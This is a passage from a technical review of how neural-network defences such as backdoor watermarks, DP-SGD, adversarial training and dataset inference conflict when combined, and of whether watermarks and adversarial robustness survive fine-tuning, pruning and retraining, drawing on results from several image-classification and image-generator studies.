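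The pairs that include adversarial training may also lose more ordinary accuracy than the verdicts suggest. On FMNIST and CIFAR-10, the statistical test did not confirm that the loss was within the ten-point limit (p = 0.15 and 0.07). It did when the limit was raised to eleven points, and Szyller and Asokan declared no conflict on this measure. That decision is weakly supported because they loosened the limit after seeing the result. The CIFAR-10 network reached 78% accuracy with the backdoor watermark and adversarial training together, compared with 88% for adversarial training alone and 82% for the watermark alone.

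### Dataset inference survives, but accuses innocent models

DP-SGD and adversarial training can both move the boundaries between classes that dataset inference measures, so either could have disturbed it. Neither did so enough to matter, as the p-value stayed below 10⁻³⁰ in every case. However, a partial weakening would not show in a result reported only as "below 10⁻³⁰".

A low p-value is useful only if independent models do not also produce one. Szyller and Asokan tested this by splitting the CIFAR-10 training data at random into two halves, then training the owner's model on one and an unrelated party's model on the other. Dataset inference gave a p-value of 10⁻²³ for the owner's model and 10⁻¹² for the unrelated one, which would have led to a false accusation of theft. This apparently happened because the two halves came from the same source and had the same statistical make-up. The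 test's designers assume that the owner's data are private and distinctive, but Szyller and Asokan reply that this is hard to guarantee, for instance when two companies buy data from the same vendor.

These false positives make the favourable results for dataset inference less reassuring, because a test that also flags independent models may keep flagging a protected model for reasons that have little to do with ownership. Asokan's later talk, *Meta concerns in ML security/privacy*, lists both false positives and false negatives as known problems of the method. Not all fingerprints share dataset inference's compatibility. Duddu and colleagues' survey cites one, built from adversarial examples, that stops working if either the owner's model or the copy has had adversarial training.

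### Weaker settings did not help

Szyller and Asokan next tried to make the three conflicting pairs work by relaxing one defence in each. For the backdoor watermark with DP-SGD, they raised ε, which weakens the privacy guarantee. Watermark accuracy improved but stayed below 50% at all three values they tried. Increasing the number of watermark images improved accuracy more than raising ε did, but the conflict remained on every dataset.

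Reducing the budget from 0.25 to 0.1 removed the conflict between the backdoor watermark and adversarial training on FMNIST, but left the network with no meaningful protection against attacks that use a budget above 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the conflict remained at every budget. Using 25 watermark images instead of 100 improved adversarial accuracy and removed the conflict on MNIST, but not on the other two datasets. It also weakened the proof of ownership, although the proof remained strong. On CIFAR-10, the probability of a chance match rose from about one in 10⁹² to one in 10¹⁸.

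The dataset watermark did worst. Under adversarial training, the loss difference stayed near zero even when 20% or 35% of the training images were marked instead of 10%, and the extra marking also reduced ordinary accuracy.

### A separate optimiser for the watermark

Their second remedy was to exempt the marked images from DP-SGD or adversarial training. They used one optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, to train on the ordinary data with the defence, and another to train on the marked images without it.

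| Pair | Measure | MNIST | FMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor watermark, DP-SGD | Watermark accuracy | 36% → 97% | 30% → 99% | 12% → 67% |
| Backdoor watermark, adversarial training | Adversarial accuracy | 88% → 89% | 51% → 51% | 65% → 69% |
| Dataset watermark, adversarial training | Loss difference | 0.001 → 0.002 | 0.000 → 0.002 | 0.003 → 0.004 |

The first figure is for the pair trained with a shared procedure, and the second is for the pair trained with separate optimisers. Exempting the watermark images from DP-SGD restored the backdoor watermark on MNIST and FMNIST without reducing ordinary accuracy. The watermark had therefore failed because DP-SGD clipped the gradients from those images and added noise, not because the network lacked the capacity for both defences. Szyller and Asokan still count CIFAR-10 as a conflict, since watermark accuracy was 67%, 30 points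 below the original, and varied between runs. That accuracy would be more than enough to prove ownership, because guessing would match 67 of 100 labels less than once in 10⁴⁰ attempts.

The exemption did little for adversarial training, as the causes of those two conflicts would suggest. The backdoor watermark was never the defence that suffered, and its images disturb the boundaries between classes whichever optimiser is used. Szyller and Asokan also doubt that a larger network would help, because theirs had already reached a low training loss, but they did not report testing this.

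Szyller and Asokan leave open whether the model trained with DP-SGD and the exemption is still private. DP-SGD guarantees privacy by restricting every update to the weights, and the watermark updates are now exempt from that restriction. They defend the method by noting that developers of private models often pre-train on public data without any privacy protection and use DP-SGD only for the private records. They add that the watermark images may not matter for privacy.

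The definition of differential privacy supports a limited version of that defence. Updates on public traffic signs do not use the private records, so they should not raise ε for those records. The watermark images get no protection, so if an owner made the watermark from customers' photographs, the claim of ε = 3 would be false for those customers. A developer who uses this remedy should state which records the guarantee covers.

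### A watermark made from stronger adversarial examples

In *Elevating Defenses*, Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis (2023) changed the watermark instead of the training procedure. They attributed the loss of robustness to the foreign images, which shift the boundaries between classes, and replaced them with adversarial examples made from the training images. Adversarial training already uses such examples, so adding a few more should disturb it less.

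The watermark has to stay distinct from the adversarial training, because otherwise any adversarially trained network might pass the ownership test. They therefore gave the watermark a larger perturbation budget than the training, 0.4 versus 0.25 on MNIST and 0.3 versus 0.15 on FMNIST. This separates the two because robustness extends only slightly beyond the training budget. Their adversarially trained MNIST network, with no watermark, labelled 92.82% of attacked images correctly at a budget of 0.25, 46.28% at 0.3 and 0.1% at 0.4.

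| Training | MNIST, adversarial accuracy | MNIST, watermark accuracy | FMNIST, adversarial accuracy | FMNIST, watermark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 92.82% | None | 70.95% | None |
| With foreign-image watermark | 88.39% | 100% | 57.75% | 100% |
| With adversarial watermark | 92.01% | 100% | 65.84% | 93% |

The second row reproduces Szyller and Asokan's finding in separate experiments, with a perfect watermark but reduced robustness. The third row shows a clear improvement and no longer counts as a conflict under Szyller and Asokan's ten-point limit, but five points of robustness are still missing on FMNIST. Thakkar and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to an unintended interaction between the two budgets. They did not report variation between runs, and they tested only two simple datasets, which did not include CIFAR-10, where Szyller and Asokan's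 conflict was most consistent.

The adversarial watermark also carried over better to stolen copies. When an attacker trained a new network on the original's answers, the copy gave the owner's labels to 54% of the watermark images on MNIST and 56% on FMNIST. The figures for the foreign-image watermark were 6% and 8%.

Other researchers had warned that watermarks of this kind could wrongly identify unmarked models. Thakkar and colleagues answer that adversarial training at such a large budget would make a network too inaccurate to use, so an innocent rival is unlikely to have trained one that way. Their answer applies better to honest mistakes than to fraud, since Asokan describes how a dishonest accuser could take adversarial examples that fool many networks, register them as a "watermark", and then claim models that others trained independently.

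### Conflicts beyond ownership checks

Fairness can also conflict with other defences during joint training. Adversarial training moves the boundaries between classes away from the training examples, whereas a fairness penalty tends to bring them closer, according to the work that Duddu and colleagues surveyed. DP-SGD can widen the differences in how a model treats demographic groups, and some theoretical results rule out a binary classifier that is private, fair and highly accurate. Most attempts to reconcile these pairs change the training objective to cover both defences, for example by giving more weight to examples from smaller groups. The developer has to plan for both defences from the start, so someone who receives a finished model can't use these methods.

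### What joint results can say about fine-tuning

Duddu and colleagues cite Szyller and Asokan's study for the claim that adversarial training suppresses the backdoors that watermarks rely on, but its results do not show this. The two defences did conflict in the experiments, but the watermark stayed at 97% or more while adversarial accuracy fell. A developer who checked only the watermark would find it intact and miss the damage. Which defence is weakened also matters for the rule that Duddu and colleagues built to predict conflicts, because the rule relies on knowing why a pair fails.

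The second claim is that defences applied one after the other during training suffer catastrophic forgetting. The works cited for this are Szyller and Asokan's, and Kemker and colleagues' on ordinary classification. Szyller and Asokan never took a network that already had one defence and fine-tuned it to add another, so their results cannot show that forgetting occurred.

Results from joint training do not reliably predict results from sequential training, in either direction. When a backdoor watermark is part of joint training, the secret images appear throughout the run, so a later update can repair the watermark if an earlier one weakens it. A client who adversarially trains a finished, watermarked model does not have those images, so nothing repairs the damage. The 97% that Szyller and Asokan measured therefore does not guarantee that the watermark would survive the client's training.

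The joint-training result for DP-SGD may overstate the damage to a watermark that the network has already learned. In joint training, the watermark failed because DP-SGD clipped the gradients of the secret images while the network was memorising them. If the network memorises them before DP-SGD begins, and the client trains only on other records, there are no such gradients to clip. Clipping also limits the size of the client's updates, and the noise moves the weights in random directions, which usually does little harm. The updates could still damage the watermark by gradually shifting the weights, but the fall from 97% to 36% does not measure that damage.

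Two studies suggest that a backdoor's strength at the end of joint training is a poor guide to how long it will last. In *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a CIFAR-10 network jointly on its ordinary task and a watermark that reached 99.56%. After 30 passes of fine-tuning on clean images, the watermark fell to 56.78%. Weng and colleagues found that fine-tuning designed to remove backdoors worked better on adversarially trained networks, even though backdoors form more easily in them. For one complex pattern on CIFAR-10, this fine-tuning cut the backdoor's success rate from 92.7% to 1.2% in an adversarially trained network and from 99.7% to 39.3% in an ordinarily trained one. This comparison is imperfect because the stamped images had correct labels in the adversarial case and false labels in the ordinary one.

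Duddu and colleagues left out ten pairs of defences in which both act during training. They suggested that future work evaluate combining these defences by training for one and then fine-tuning for the other.

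## Watermarks after further training

Several research groups have trained finished, watermarked networks further, and the outcomes range from complete loss of the mark to no loss at all.

### Why a backdoor watermark is exposed

When a client fine-tunes a network on new photographs, the training usually reinforces much of what the network originally learned, because what it learns from one photograph of a cat helps it recognise others. But this training does not reinforce a backdoor watermark, which often depends on just one or two hundred unusual images, because nothing in the client's data supports those images' labels.

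*Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Heng and colleagues, 2025) describes the loss of the watermark as catastrophic forgetting between two dissimilar tasks, labelling the secret images and labelling the client's data. However, this dissimilarity could also protect the watermark, because training on photographs that share few features with the secret images may not disturb the features the watermark needs.

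### A backdoor defence that removes the owner's mark

Duddu and colleagues ran the clearest test on a classifier. They stamped a white 5×5-pixel patch on a tenth of the FMNIST training images, gave those images the owner's label, and trained a small network on the whole set. The network gave that label to 99.91% of stamped test images, compared with 9.98% for a network that had never seen the patch. They then fine-tuned the last layers on about 6,000 unstamped images, a random tenth of the training set.

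Watermark accuracy fell to 10.18%. A network that ignores the patch would score about the same, because a tenth of the test images belong to the owner's chosen class. By the relative regression rate, the second step undid 99.8% of what the first had achieved. Ordinary accuracy did not reveal the loss, since it was 90.15% with the watermark alone and 89.48% after fine-tuning.

The same patch served as the dataset watermark, which is cruder than the faint marks of *Radioactive data*. The owner detects it with a statistical test that compares the network's output probabilities on 100 stamped images and 100 clean ones. The detection rate fell from 100% to 0% after further training.

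Duddu and colleagues chose this fine-tuning as a defence against malicious backdoors, which attackers plant by stamping training images in the same way. In their experiments, the attacker's backdoor and the owner's watermark were the same white patch, so when the fine-tuning removed the backdoor as intended, it also removed the watermark. Afterwards, the attacker's success rate and the watermark accuracy were both 10.18%, with a standard deviation of 0.46 points. These are the same measurement, so any value that was good for one defence was bad for the other. The experiment therefore does not show whether removing an attacker's backdoor would also remove an owner's watermark of a different design.

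The procedure is ordinary training on correctly labelled clothing, though, and does not target the patch. A client who had never heard of backdoors could do the same to refresh a model. The watermark could thus have been lost to drift rather than to a conflict with the new training, and Duddu and colleagues report no control runs that would separate the two. They also did not fine-tune a watermarked network with adversarial training or DP-SGD, so the available results for those pairs come from joint training.

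Using more marked images did not preserve the watermark. Duddu and colleagues tried two patch sizes and stamped 10%, 20% or 30% of the training set, and the conflict remained in all six settings for both kinds of watermark. Thirty per cent of the FMNIST training set is 18,000 images, so a shortage of examples can't be the whole reason watermarks fail.

On the face photographs of UTKFace, the results varied widely between runs. Watermark accuracy after fine-tuning averaged 46.92% with a standard deviation of 36.92 points, so some networks kept most of the watermark and others lost most of it. Dataset-watermark detection averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 40 points, as happens when four runs out of five succeed completely and one fails completely. Results varied about as much when the second step was used alone against a malicious backdoor, with no watermark to remove, and the attacker's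 success rate was 56.62% ± 37.83 points. Duddu and colleagues do not explain the variation. Two possible reasons are that a tenth of this dataset is only about 1,200 faces, and that the last layers make up a smaller part of the deeper network they used for it.

### Pruning the patch away

Pruning is a useful comparison because it deletes weights instead of retraining them. It relies on stamped and clean images activating different parts of the network, and removes the parts that seem to respond to the stamp. Duddu and colleagues applied it to three watermarks, one of which they added through the training objective instead of the data.

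| Watermark | Second step | FMNIST | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor watermark | Fine-tuning on clean data | 99.91% → 10.18% ± 0.46 | 100% → 46.92% ± 36.92 |
| Dataset watermark | Fine-tuning on clean data | 100% → 0% | 100% → 80% ± 40 |
| Backdoor watermark | Pruning | 99.91% → 71.31% ± 14.10 | 100% → 0% |
| Dataset watermark | Pruning | 100% → 80% ± 40 | Conflict |
| Watermark in the objective | Pruning | 85.61% → 58.65% ± 19.23 | 93.74% → 99.73% ± 0.29 |

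The figures are watermark accuracy, or the detection rate for the dataset watermark, with standard deviations over five runs.

The backdoor watermark survived only where pruning worked badly. On FMNIST, where pruning alone left attackers with a 66.44% success rate, 71% of the watermark remained. On UTKFace, pruning removed the patch completely, but ordinary accuracy dropped from about 80% to 64%.

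One apparent success has the same explanation. With a smaller patch on 30% of the FMNIST images, dataset-watermark detection returned to 100% after pruning, and Duddu and colleagues counted the conflict as resolved on that dataset. But the watermark survived because pruning had not removed the backdoor, and 59.90% of stamped images still received the attacker's label.

The watermark in the objective came from a method that trains the network to keep its mark when noise disturbs the weights. On UTKFace, the watermark completely withstood pruning, but the backdoor defence failed, with a 99.60% success rate for the attacker.

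### Fine-tuning with no defensive aim

Ngo and colleagues tested the more common situation, in which a client fine-tunes a classifier to improve it. They divided the CIFAR-10 training photographs into about 35,000 for the original training and 15,000 for fine-tuning, and used 200 secret images as the watermark. The client keeps the original task and labels, which makes this an easier test for the watermark than many real cases. A client with different labels would normally replace the last layer, and the network could then no longer output the labels that the owner needs to check.

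The experiments used two kinds of network, a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer (ViT), and compared five ways of embedding the watermark. Fine-tuning updated every layer for 50 passes through the data, at learning rates of 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.001.

| Scheme | How it embeds the mark | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | Mixes the secret images into the training data | Declined |
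| ROWBACK | Trains different groups of layers in turn, to spread the mark evenly | Declined most in most ResNet settings |
| Certified watermark | Averages gradients over 50 noisy copies of the weights | Declined, with no consistent advantage |
| Entangled watermark | Ties the internal features of secret images to those of ordinary ones | Declined, with no consistent advantage |
| Adversarial parametric perturbation | Trains the mark to withstand harmful changes to the weights | Best on the ViT, where it held up well at the lowest rate |

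Nearly all the marks had started at or close to 100%. Ngo and colleagues could not run ROWBACK or the entangled watermark on the ViT, so they could compare the last scheme with only two others there. On the ResNet, no scheme was consistently best. ROWBACK's poor results suggest that spreading a mark evenly helps little when the client trains every layer, since each layer then holds a part of the mark that training can damage.

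Adi and colleagues had been more optimistic about fine-tuning, but their results suggest that the timing of the watermark matters. Watermarks embedded from the start of training survived as well as or better than those added to a finished network. The team also considered a thief who adds a second set of secret images to an already watermarked model. Fine-tuning sharply reduced accuracy on the thief's set without reducing accuracy on the original set.

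The type of secret image mattered too. Ngo and colleagues used four types: training photographs with added noise, training photographs with text printed over them, adversarial examples made from training photographs, and photographs of house numbers from another dataset. Accuracy on the noisy images rose and fell from one pass to the next, even at the lowest learning rate, so an owner who checks a noise-based watermark only once could easily measure it at a high or low point.

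In most settings, watermarks that gave all 200 images the same label lasted better than those that used several labels, and the difference was clearer on the ViT. Ngo and colleagues suggest that several labels take up more of the network's capacity and leave fewer examples for each. However, a single label can be weaker evidence of ownership. Random guessing would rarely match many varied labels, but an unmarked network might put most of the house numbers in the class the owner chose. Owners who use one label therefore need to test it on unmarked networks first.

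### Watermarks that come back

A watermark can remain in the weights even when its accuracy is low after fine-tuning. Ngo and colleagues trained the fine-tuned networks for 30 more passes on the original training photographs, without the secret images. Watermark accuracy often rose again, in some cases to 100%. After fine-tuning at the lowest rate, accuracy recovered for noisy images, adversarial examples and house numbers on both kinds of network. This resembles the rapid relearning that French described in older networks.

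They explain the watermark's return by a basin of attraction, the region of weights from which training leads back to the same low point of the loss. The original training found a low point that worked for both the photographs and the secret images. If fine-tuning leaves the weights inside that basin, training on the photographs alone can return them to that low point and restore the watermark.

Several of their results fit this account. Recovery was less reliable after fine-tuning at higher learning rates, which presumably moved the weights further. It also failed in stolen copies that had learned by imitating the watermarked network's answers. Such a copy starts from its own weights and may never have been in the original basin. Some copies began with a fair amount of the watermark, up to 69% for house numbers on a ResNet, but retraining did not raise the figure and sometimes lowered it.

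The house-number watermarks recovered most clearly, which supports the idea that unusual images can be safer because fine-tuning disturbs fewer of their features. The printed-text watermarks recovered worst, and their accuracy sometimes fell further. These images are ordinary training photographs with text added, so fine-tuning and retraining both directly affect most of their features.

Recovering the watermark could help an owner prove that a model is theirs, but only if they can have the suspect model retrained, for example through a paid fine-tuning service or by an impartial examiner. The proof also assumes that the same retraining would not raise watermark accuracy in an unmarked network. Ngo and colleagues give this assumption as the intuition behind their method, and a careful examiner would want to test it by retraining an unmarked network alongside the suspect model.

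Another experiment mixed original photographs into the fine-tuning itself, adding one batch of them after every two batches of new data. On the ResNet, this clearly helped the watermarks made from noisy images and house numbers, but not those made from text or adversarial examples. On the ViT, it mainly helped the watermarks made from house numbers.

### A mark read from the weights

An owner who can inspect the weights can look for a watermark there instead of in the network's answers. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2025) presents a method of this kind called NeuralMark, which hides a 256-bit string in one layer while the network learns its main task.

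The owner starts with a secret matrix of random numbers, K, and a hash function turns K into the 256 bits. The bits also decide which weights carry the mark. The owner lays the string along the layer's weights repeatedly, keeps each weight that falls on a 1, and repeats the process on what remains. After four rounds, about a sixteenth of the weights are left. The owner averages these in groups to get a shorter list, w, and reads the mark as

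b̃ = σ(wK)

where σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. Values above 0.5 count as ones and the rest as zeros. During training, a penalty pushes b̃ towards the owner's bits.

The score is the share of bits that match, so an unmarked network scores about 50%, whereas it would usually score 10% on a backdoor watermark with ten labels. Yao and colleagues require at least 226 of the 256 bits to match, or 88.28%. A forger who picked another key would have less than a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of reaching that level.

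They then fine-tuned marked networks on new datasets for 100 passes, with a new, randomly initialised last layer. NeuralMark kept 100% of its watermark bits in all eight combinations of dataset and network. Three other weight-based methods did almost as well, scoring at least 92.18%, so the result owes more to the general weight-based approach than to NeuralMark's refinements.

The methods' results diverged when Yao and colleagues trained only the watermarked layer and the last layer. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 trained first on CIFAR-10 and then on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

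| Layers trained | NeuralMark | VanillaMark | GreedyMark | VoteMark | Accuracy with NeuralMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 97.26% | 100% | 98.04% | 71.67% |
| Marked layer and last layer | 100% | 70.31% | 82.42% | 71.87% | 49.77% |

Training fewer layers damaged the three rival watermarks more and pushed them all below the threshold. With everything else frozen, the marked layer had to do much more of the adapting. Yao and colleagues regard this attack as a failure because it reduced the network's accuracy so much. The loss was smaller in some other cases, such as a move from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 that ended at 88.83% instead of 93.74%.

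A high enough learning rate also damaged NeuralMark's watermark. On that same move, with all layers training, every bit matched at a rate of 0.005, but only 96.87% matched at 0.01. Without the averaging step, only 81.64% matched at 0.01, which is too low to prove ownership. Averaging helps because small changes to individual weights partly cancel out.

The random key probably helps as well. A bit changes only if the weights move far enough in the direction defined by its column of K, and nothing about a client's photographs particularly favours that direction. Curvature can steer fine-tuning towards the directions that an earlier task depends on, but a random key has no such connection with image features. The drawback is that the owner needs access to the weights to read the mark, which is impossible if a suspect offers the model only through an online service.

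### Marks in image generators

Watermarks in image generators identify the pictures that a model produces. Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, trained generators to hide a fixed 64-bit message in every image. The watermark can be built into either the generator, which produces a compressed version of the image called a latent, or the decoder, which turns the latent into pixels.

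To build a watermark into image generators, Rebuffi and colleagues trained them further on latents that already carried the watermark's message. They did this with a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step, and an autoregressive model, which predicts an image piece by piece. An extractor network then recovered 99.53% of the message's bits from the diffusion model's unaltered images and 94.85% from the autoregressive model's.

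They next fine-tuned the generator with LoRA on just 50 unmarked images of a single class, to imitate a user adapting it to a personal collection.

| Learning rate | Diffusion model, bit accuracy | Autoregressive model, bit accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.995 | 0.949 |
| 0.00001, after 2,500 steps | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 0.0001 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, so the diffusion model lost about a third of its advantage over chance at the lower rate and about three fifths at the higher rate. At an accuracy of 0.70, a typical image matches 45 of the 64 bits. About one in 1,200 unmarked images would match at least that many by chance, so a match is weak evidence when someone is checking millions of pictures. An owner could combine many images from the same model, but if the extractor keeps getting the same bits wrong, each extra image adds less evidence than it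 would if the errors were independent.

Fine-tuning the generator would not affect a watermark in the decoder, because it changes no decoder weights. A user can still remove that watermark by replacing the decoder with an unmarked one. A watermark in the generator survives changes to the decoder but weakens when someone fine-tunes the generator. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore recommend marking the generator when an unmarked decoder is already public, and marking the decoder when users will often update the generator.

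### Where the mark sits and how far the weights move

The location of the watermark explains much of the gap between Duddu and colleagues' 10% and Yao and colleagues' 100%. A backdoor watermark depends on every layer between the image and the label, so changing any of them can break it. Duddu and colleagues removed theirs by training only the last layers, and the earlier layers may still have detected the patch. NeuralMark is read from a single layer and doesn't depend on how the network responds to an image, so Yao and colleagues could replace the last layer entirely and still read every bit.

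How far the weights move during fine-tuning explains part of the remaining variation in watermark survival. Higher learning rates weakened the mark in the image generators and in NeuralMark, and they made recovery less reliable in Ngo and colleagues' classifiers. But none of these studies reports how far the weights moved, and their learning rates are not comparable. Ngo and colleagues used Adam, which rescales the gradient for each weight, while Yao and colleagues used gradient descent with momentum, so a rate of 0.001 can move the weights much further in one study than in the other. A fairer comparison would put a backdoor watermark and a weight-based mark in the same network and fine-tune it once, which none of the studies did.

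Direction also matters, as Yao and colleagues showed in tests with a second watermark. The attacker fine-tunes the stolen network while embedding a new mark in the layer that holds the old one, and can raise the new mark's weight in the training objective. The results below are for the original VoteMark watermark as a ResNet-18 moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100.

| Weight on the attacker's mark | Original mark detected | Classification accuracy |
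|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 98.04% | 72.27% |
| 1 | 98.43% | 72.97% |
| 10 | 98.04% | 72.08% |
| 50 | 97.26% | 72.38% |
| 100 | 93.75% | 72.72% |
| 1,000 | 56.64% | 70.73% |

At the lowest weight, the second watermark damaged the original no more than ordinary fine-tuning did. At the highest, it reduced detection of the original almost to chance, while classification accuracy fell by less than two points. This pattern is expected if training the second watermark works directly against the first, rather than just causing the network's parameters to drift. NeuralMark kept all its bits at every weight, because a different key selects mostly different parameters within the layer. Its detection rate in this test fell below the threshold only at a learning rate of 0.1, where it was 60.54% and the network classified just 51.88% of the images correctly.

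## Adversarial robustness after further training

Adversarial robustness depends on a network's outputs throughout a small region around every image it may receive, whereas a backdoor watermark depends on its outputs for a hundred or so secret images. Ordinary fine-tuning computes the loss only on the clean image at the centre of each region, so the loss can fall there while rising towards the edges.

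### A loss computed on clean images

Suppose a classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the products, and answers correctly when the total is positive. The input has one strong value of 1 and a hundred weak values of 0.05 each. An attacker can shift each value by up to 0.1.

| Weight on the strong value | Weight on each weak value | Total, clean input | Total, attacked input |
|---|---|---|---|
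| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | −4.1 |

Adversarial training keeps the weights on the hundred weak values at zero, because a weight of 1 on a weak value adds 0.05 to the total but lets the attacker subtract 0.1. Ordinary training then raises all hundred weights, because raising each one increases the network's confidence in the right answer. Once the weights pass 0.18, the attack succeeds, even though accuracy on clean inputs is still 100%.

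Real networks also seem to learn fragile patterns like these. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) covers 231 models and seven fine-tuning methods. Robustness on the new task first rose with accuracy, then peaked and declined as fine-tuning went on. Adversarial accuracy will usually rise at first even if a network's features are becoming more fragile, because a network that can't yet do the new task gets both clean and attacked images wrong.

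*How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) proves that a network's loss under attack on a new task is at most a combination of its ordinary loss on that task and a term that reflects how stable its internal features are under attack. Fine-tuning on clean data lowers the ordinary loss but does nothing to limit the second term unless the developer freezes the layers that compute the features.

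### Clean fine-tuning on a new task

In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) first tested which layers robustness depends on. They divided adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 17 blocks of layers each. They then replaced the weights in the last few blocks with random ones and trained only those blocks on clean images from the same dataset. Adversarial accuracy rose slightly when they retrained just the final layers, but dropped suddenly as they retrained more blocks. By contrast, Duddu and colleagues erased the white-patch watermark by training only the last layers.

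Shafahi and colleagues then moved the robust CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10. The new task has new labels and needs a new last layer, so nobody can measure adversarial accuracy on the old task afterwards. The useful comparison is between different ways of adapting the same network. One was to freeze everything except the last layer. Another was to train every layer while adding a penalty for drifting away from the robust network's features, a form of distillation:

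loss = ordinary loss on the new task + λ · ‖z(x, θ) − z(x, θ1)‖

Here z(x, θ) is the list of features just before the last layer, θ1 is the robust network's original weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training updated only the last layer for the first half of each run, then all the layers. The attack took 20 steps and could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

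| Adaptation to CIFAR-10 | Ordinary accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network, features frozen | 83.05% | 0.00% |
| Robust network, features frozen | 72.05% | 17.70% |
| Robust network, all layers, λ = 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| Robust network, all layers, λ = 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
| Robust network, all layers, λ = 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% |
| Robust network, all layers, λ = 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
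| Robust network, all layers, λ = 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |

With λ close to zero, the run was practically plain fine-tuning, and it removed almost all the robustness that frozen features had carried over. If we use the two frozen networks in place of M0 and M1, the relative regression rate is 0.97. A client who looked only at ordinary accuracy would have picked this version, because it scored highest.

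At λ = 0.005, distillation kept nearly all the robustness, and its accuracy on clean images was seven points higher than the frozen network's but almost ten points lower than that of plain fine-tuning. If simple drift had caused the loss of robustness, preventing it would have reduced accuracy less, so some of the accuracy gained on the new task probably depended on fragile features.

Distillation is practical because the robust network the client starts from supplies the features to imitate, and the method needs no adversarial examples. Protecting a watermark, by contrast, requires the secret images. It is less clear why distillation works, since the penalty compares the two networks' features only on clean images and does not directly stop them from diverging on attacked ones.

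How strong the penalty must be to preserve robustness depends on the new task. When Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned the CIFAR-100 network on clean CIFAR-100 images with λ = 0.001, adversarial accuracy was 24.31%, slightly above the original 22.76%. When they fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 with the same λ, adversarial accuracy was 4.70%, about a quarter of the figure with frozen features. Frozen features also transfer less robustness to unfamiliar classes. They trained a network on half the CIFAR-100 classes, then retrained its last layer. Adversarial accuracy was 25.16% when they retrained on the same half and 15.86% when they retrained on the other half.

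*CARTL* (2021) reports the same pattern for two other transfers, from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 with a different network and from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Training the last few layers raised both accuracy and robustness. Training more layers raised accuracy further, but robustness quickly fell to a negligible level.

### When the attack is too weak

Fine-tuning can also make robustness look better preserved than it is. Shafahi and colleagues saw this when they trained extra layers for CIFAR-100 on top of features from an undefended ImageNet network, which should have no robustness to pass on. Under the usual 20-step attack, adversarial accuracy rose from 0% with no extra layers to 6.61% with five.

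They suspected that the attack had failed. The enlarged network could fit its training data perfectly, which leaves the loss almost flat, so an attack that uses the gradient of the loss has almost no gradient to follow. They switched to an attack by Carlini and Wagner, whose objective does not flatten this way, and accuracy fell back to 0%.

Fine-tuning often ends in a near-perfect fit, so an attack that worked well on M1 may work badly on M2. The distillation results above come only from the 20-step attack, and a stronger attack might lower them. For the frozen robust network, the Carlini–Wagner attack gave almost the same figure as the first attack (17.43% compared with 17.70%).

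### Training for robustness again

A developer can use adversarial training for the new task as well, instead of relying on inherited robustness. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) describes the standard practice as keeping the perturbation size fixed throughout training, and proposes changing it on a schedule instead. The paper studies how undefended networks gain robustness, so its results can't show whether an earlier defence survives.

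Shafahi and colleagues compared adversarial fine-tuning with clean training on top of frozen robust features from ImageNet, using subsets of CIFAR-100. With very few examples per class, the frozen features gave higher ordinary and adversarial accuracy, with about a third of the computation. With more data, adversarial fine-tuning gave more robustness.

In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, methods that changed middle layers, such as attention layers, achieved a better balance between accuracy and robustness than methods that trained the whole network or only the outer layers. That study covered five datasets for adversarial attacks, but *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) describes a comprehensive evaluation across attacks and datasets as still to be done.

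### Fine-tuning against a different attack

Robustness can also fade when the second step is itself adversarial training, if its attacks limit the change to an image in a different way from those in the first step. An l∞ budget caps the change to any single value, an l2 budget caps the Euclidean length of the change, and an l1 budget caps the sum of the absolute changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. An attacker with an l∞ budget of 8/255 can alter all of them slightly, for a total change of about 96. An attacker with an l1 budget of 12 can change a dozen values by the full range and leave the rest as they were.

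Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models*, fine-tuned some of the most robust networks available against another kind of attack for just three passes through CIFAR-10. They wanted to gain the new robustness with little training, but they also measured robustness to the original kind of attack.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | l∞ | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
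| Trained against l∞ | 90.7% | 65.6% | 66.9% | 8.1% |
| Then against l2 | 92.8% | 47.4% | 80.0% | 34.0% |
| Then against l1 instead | 92.4% | 33.9% | 74.7% | 70.2% |
| Trained against l2 | 94.1% | 43.1% | 81.7% | 34.6% |
| Then against l∞ | 92.3% | 58.5% | 73.5% | 11.4% |
| Then against l1 instead | 92.8% | 29.2% | 75.7% | 68.9% |

Three passes of l1 training cut accuracy under l∞ attack almost in half, while ordinary accuracy rose. Accuracy under l2 attack fell by only six to eight points. Croce and Hein describe l2 attacks as intermediate between the other two kinds, so training against either l1 or l∞ attacks still gives some protection against l2 attacks. The l1 and l∞ attacks have much less in common. On ImageNet, a single pass of l1 training lowered one transformer's l∞ accuracy from 41.7% to 25.2%.

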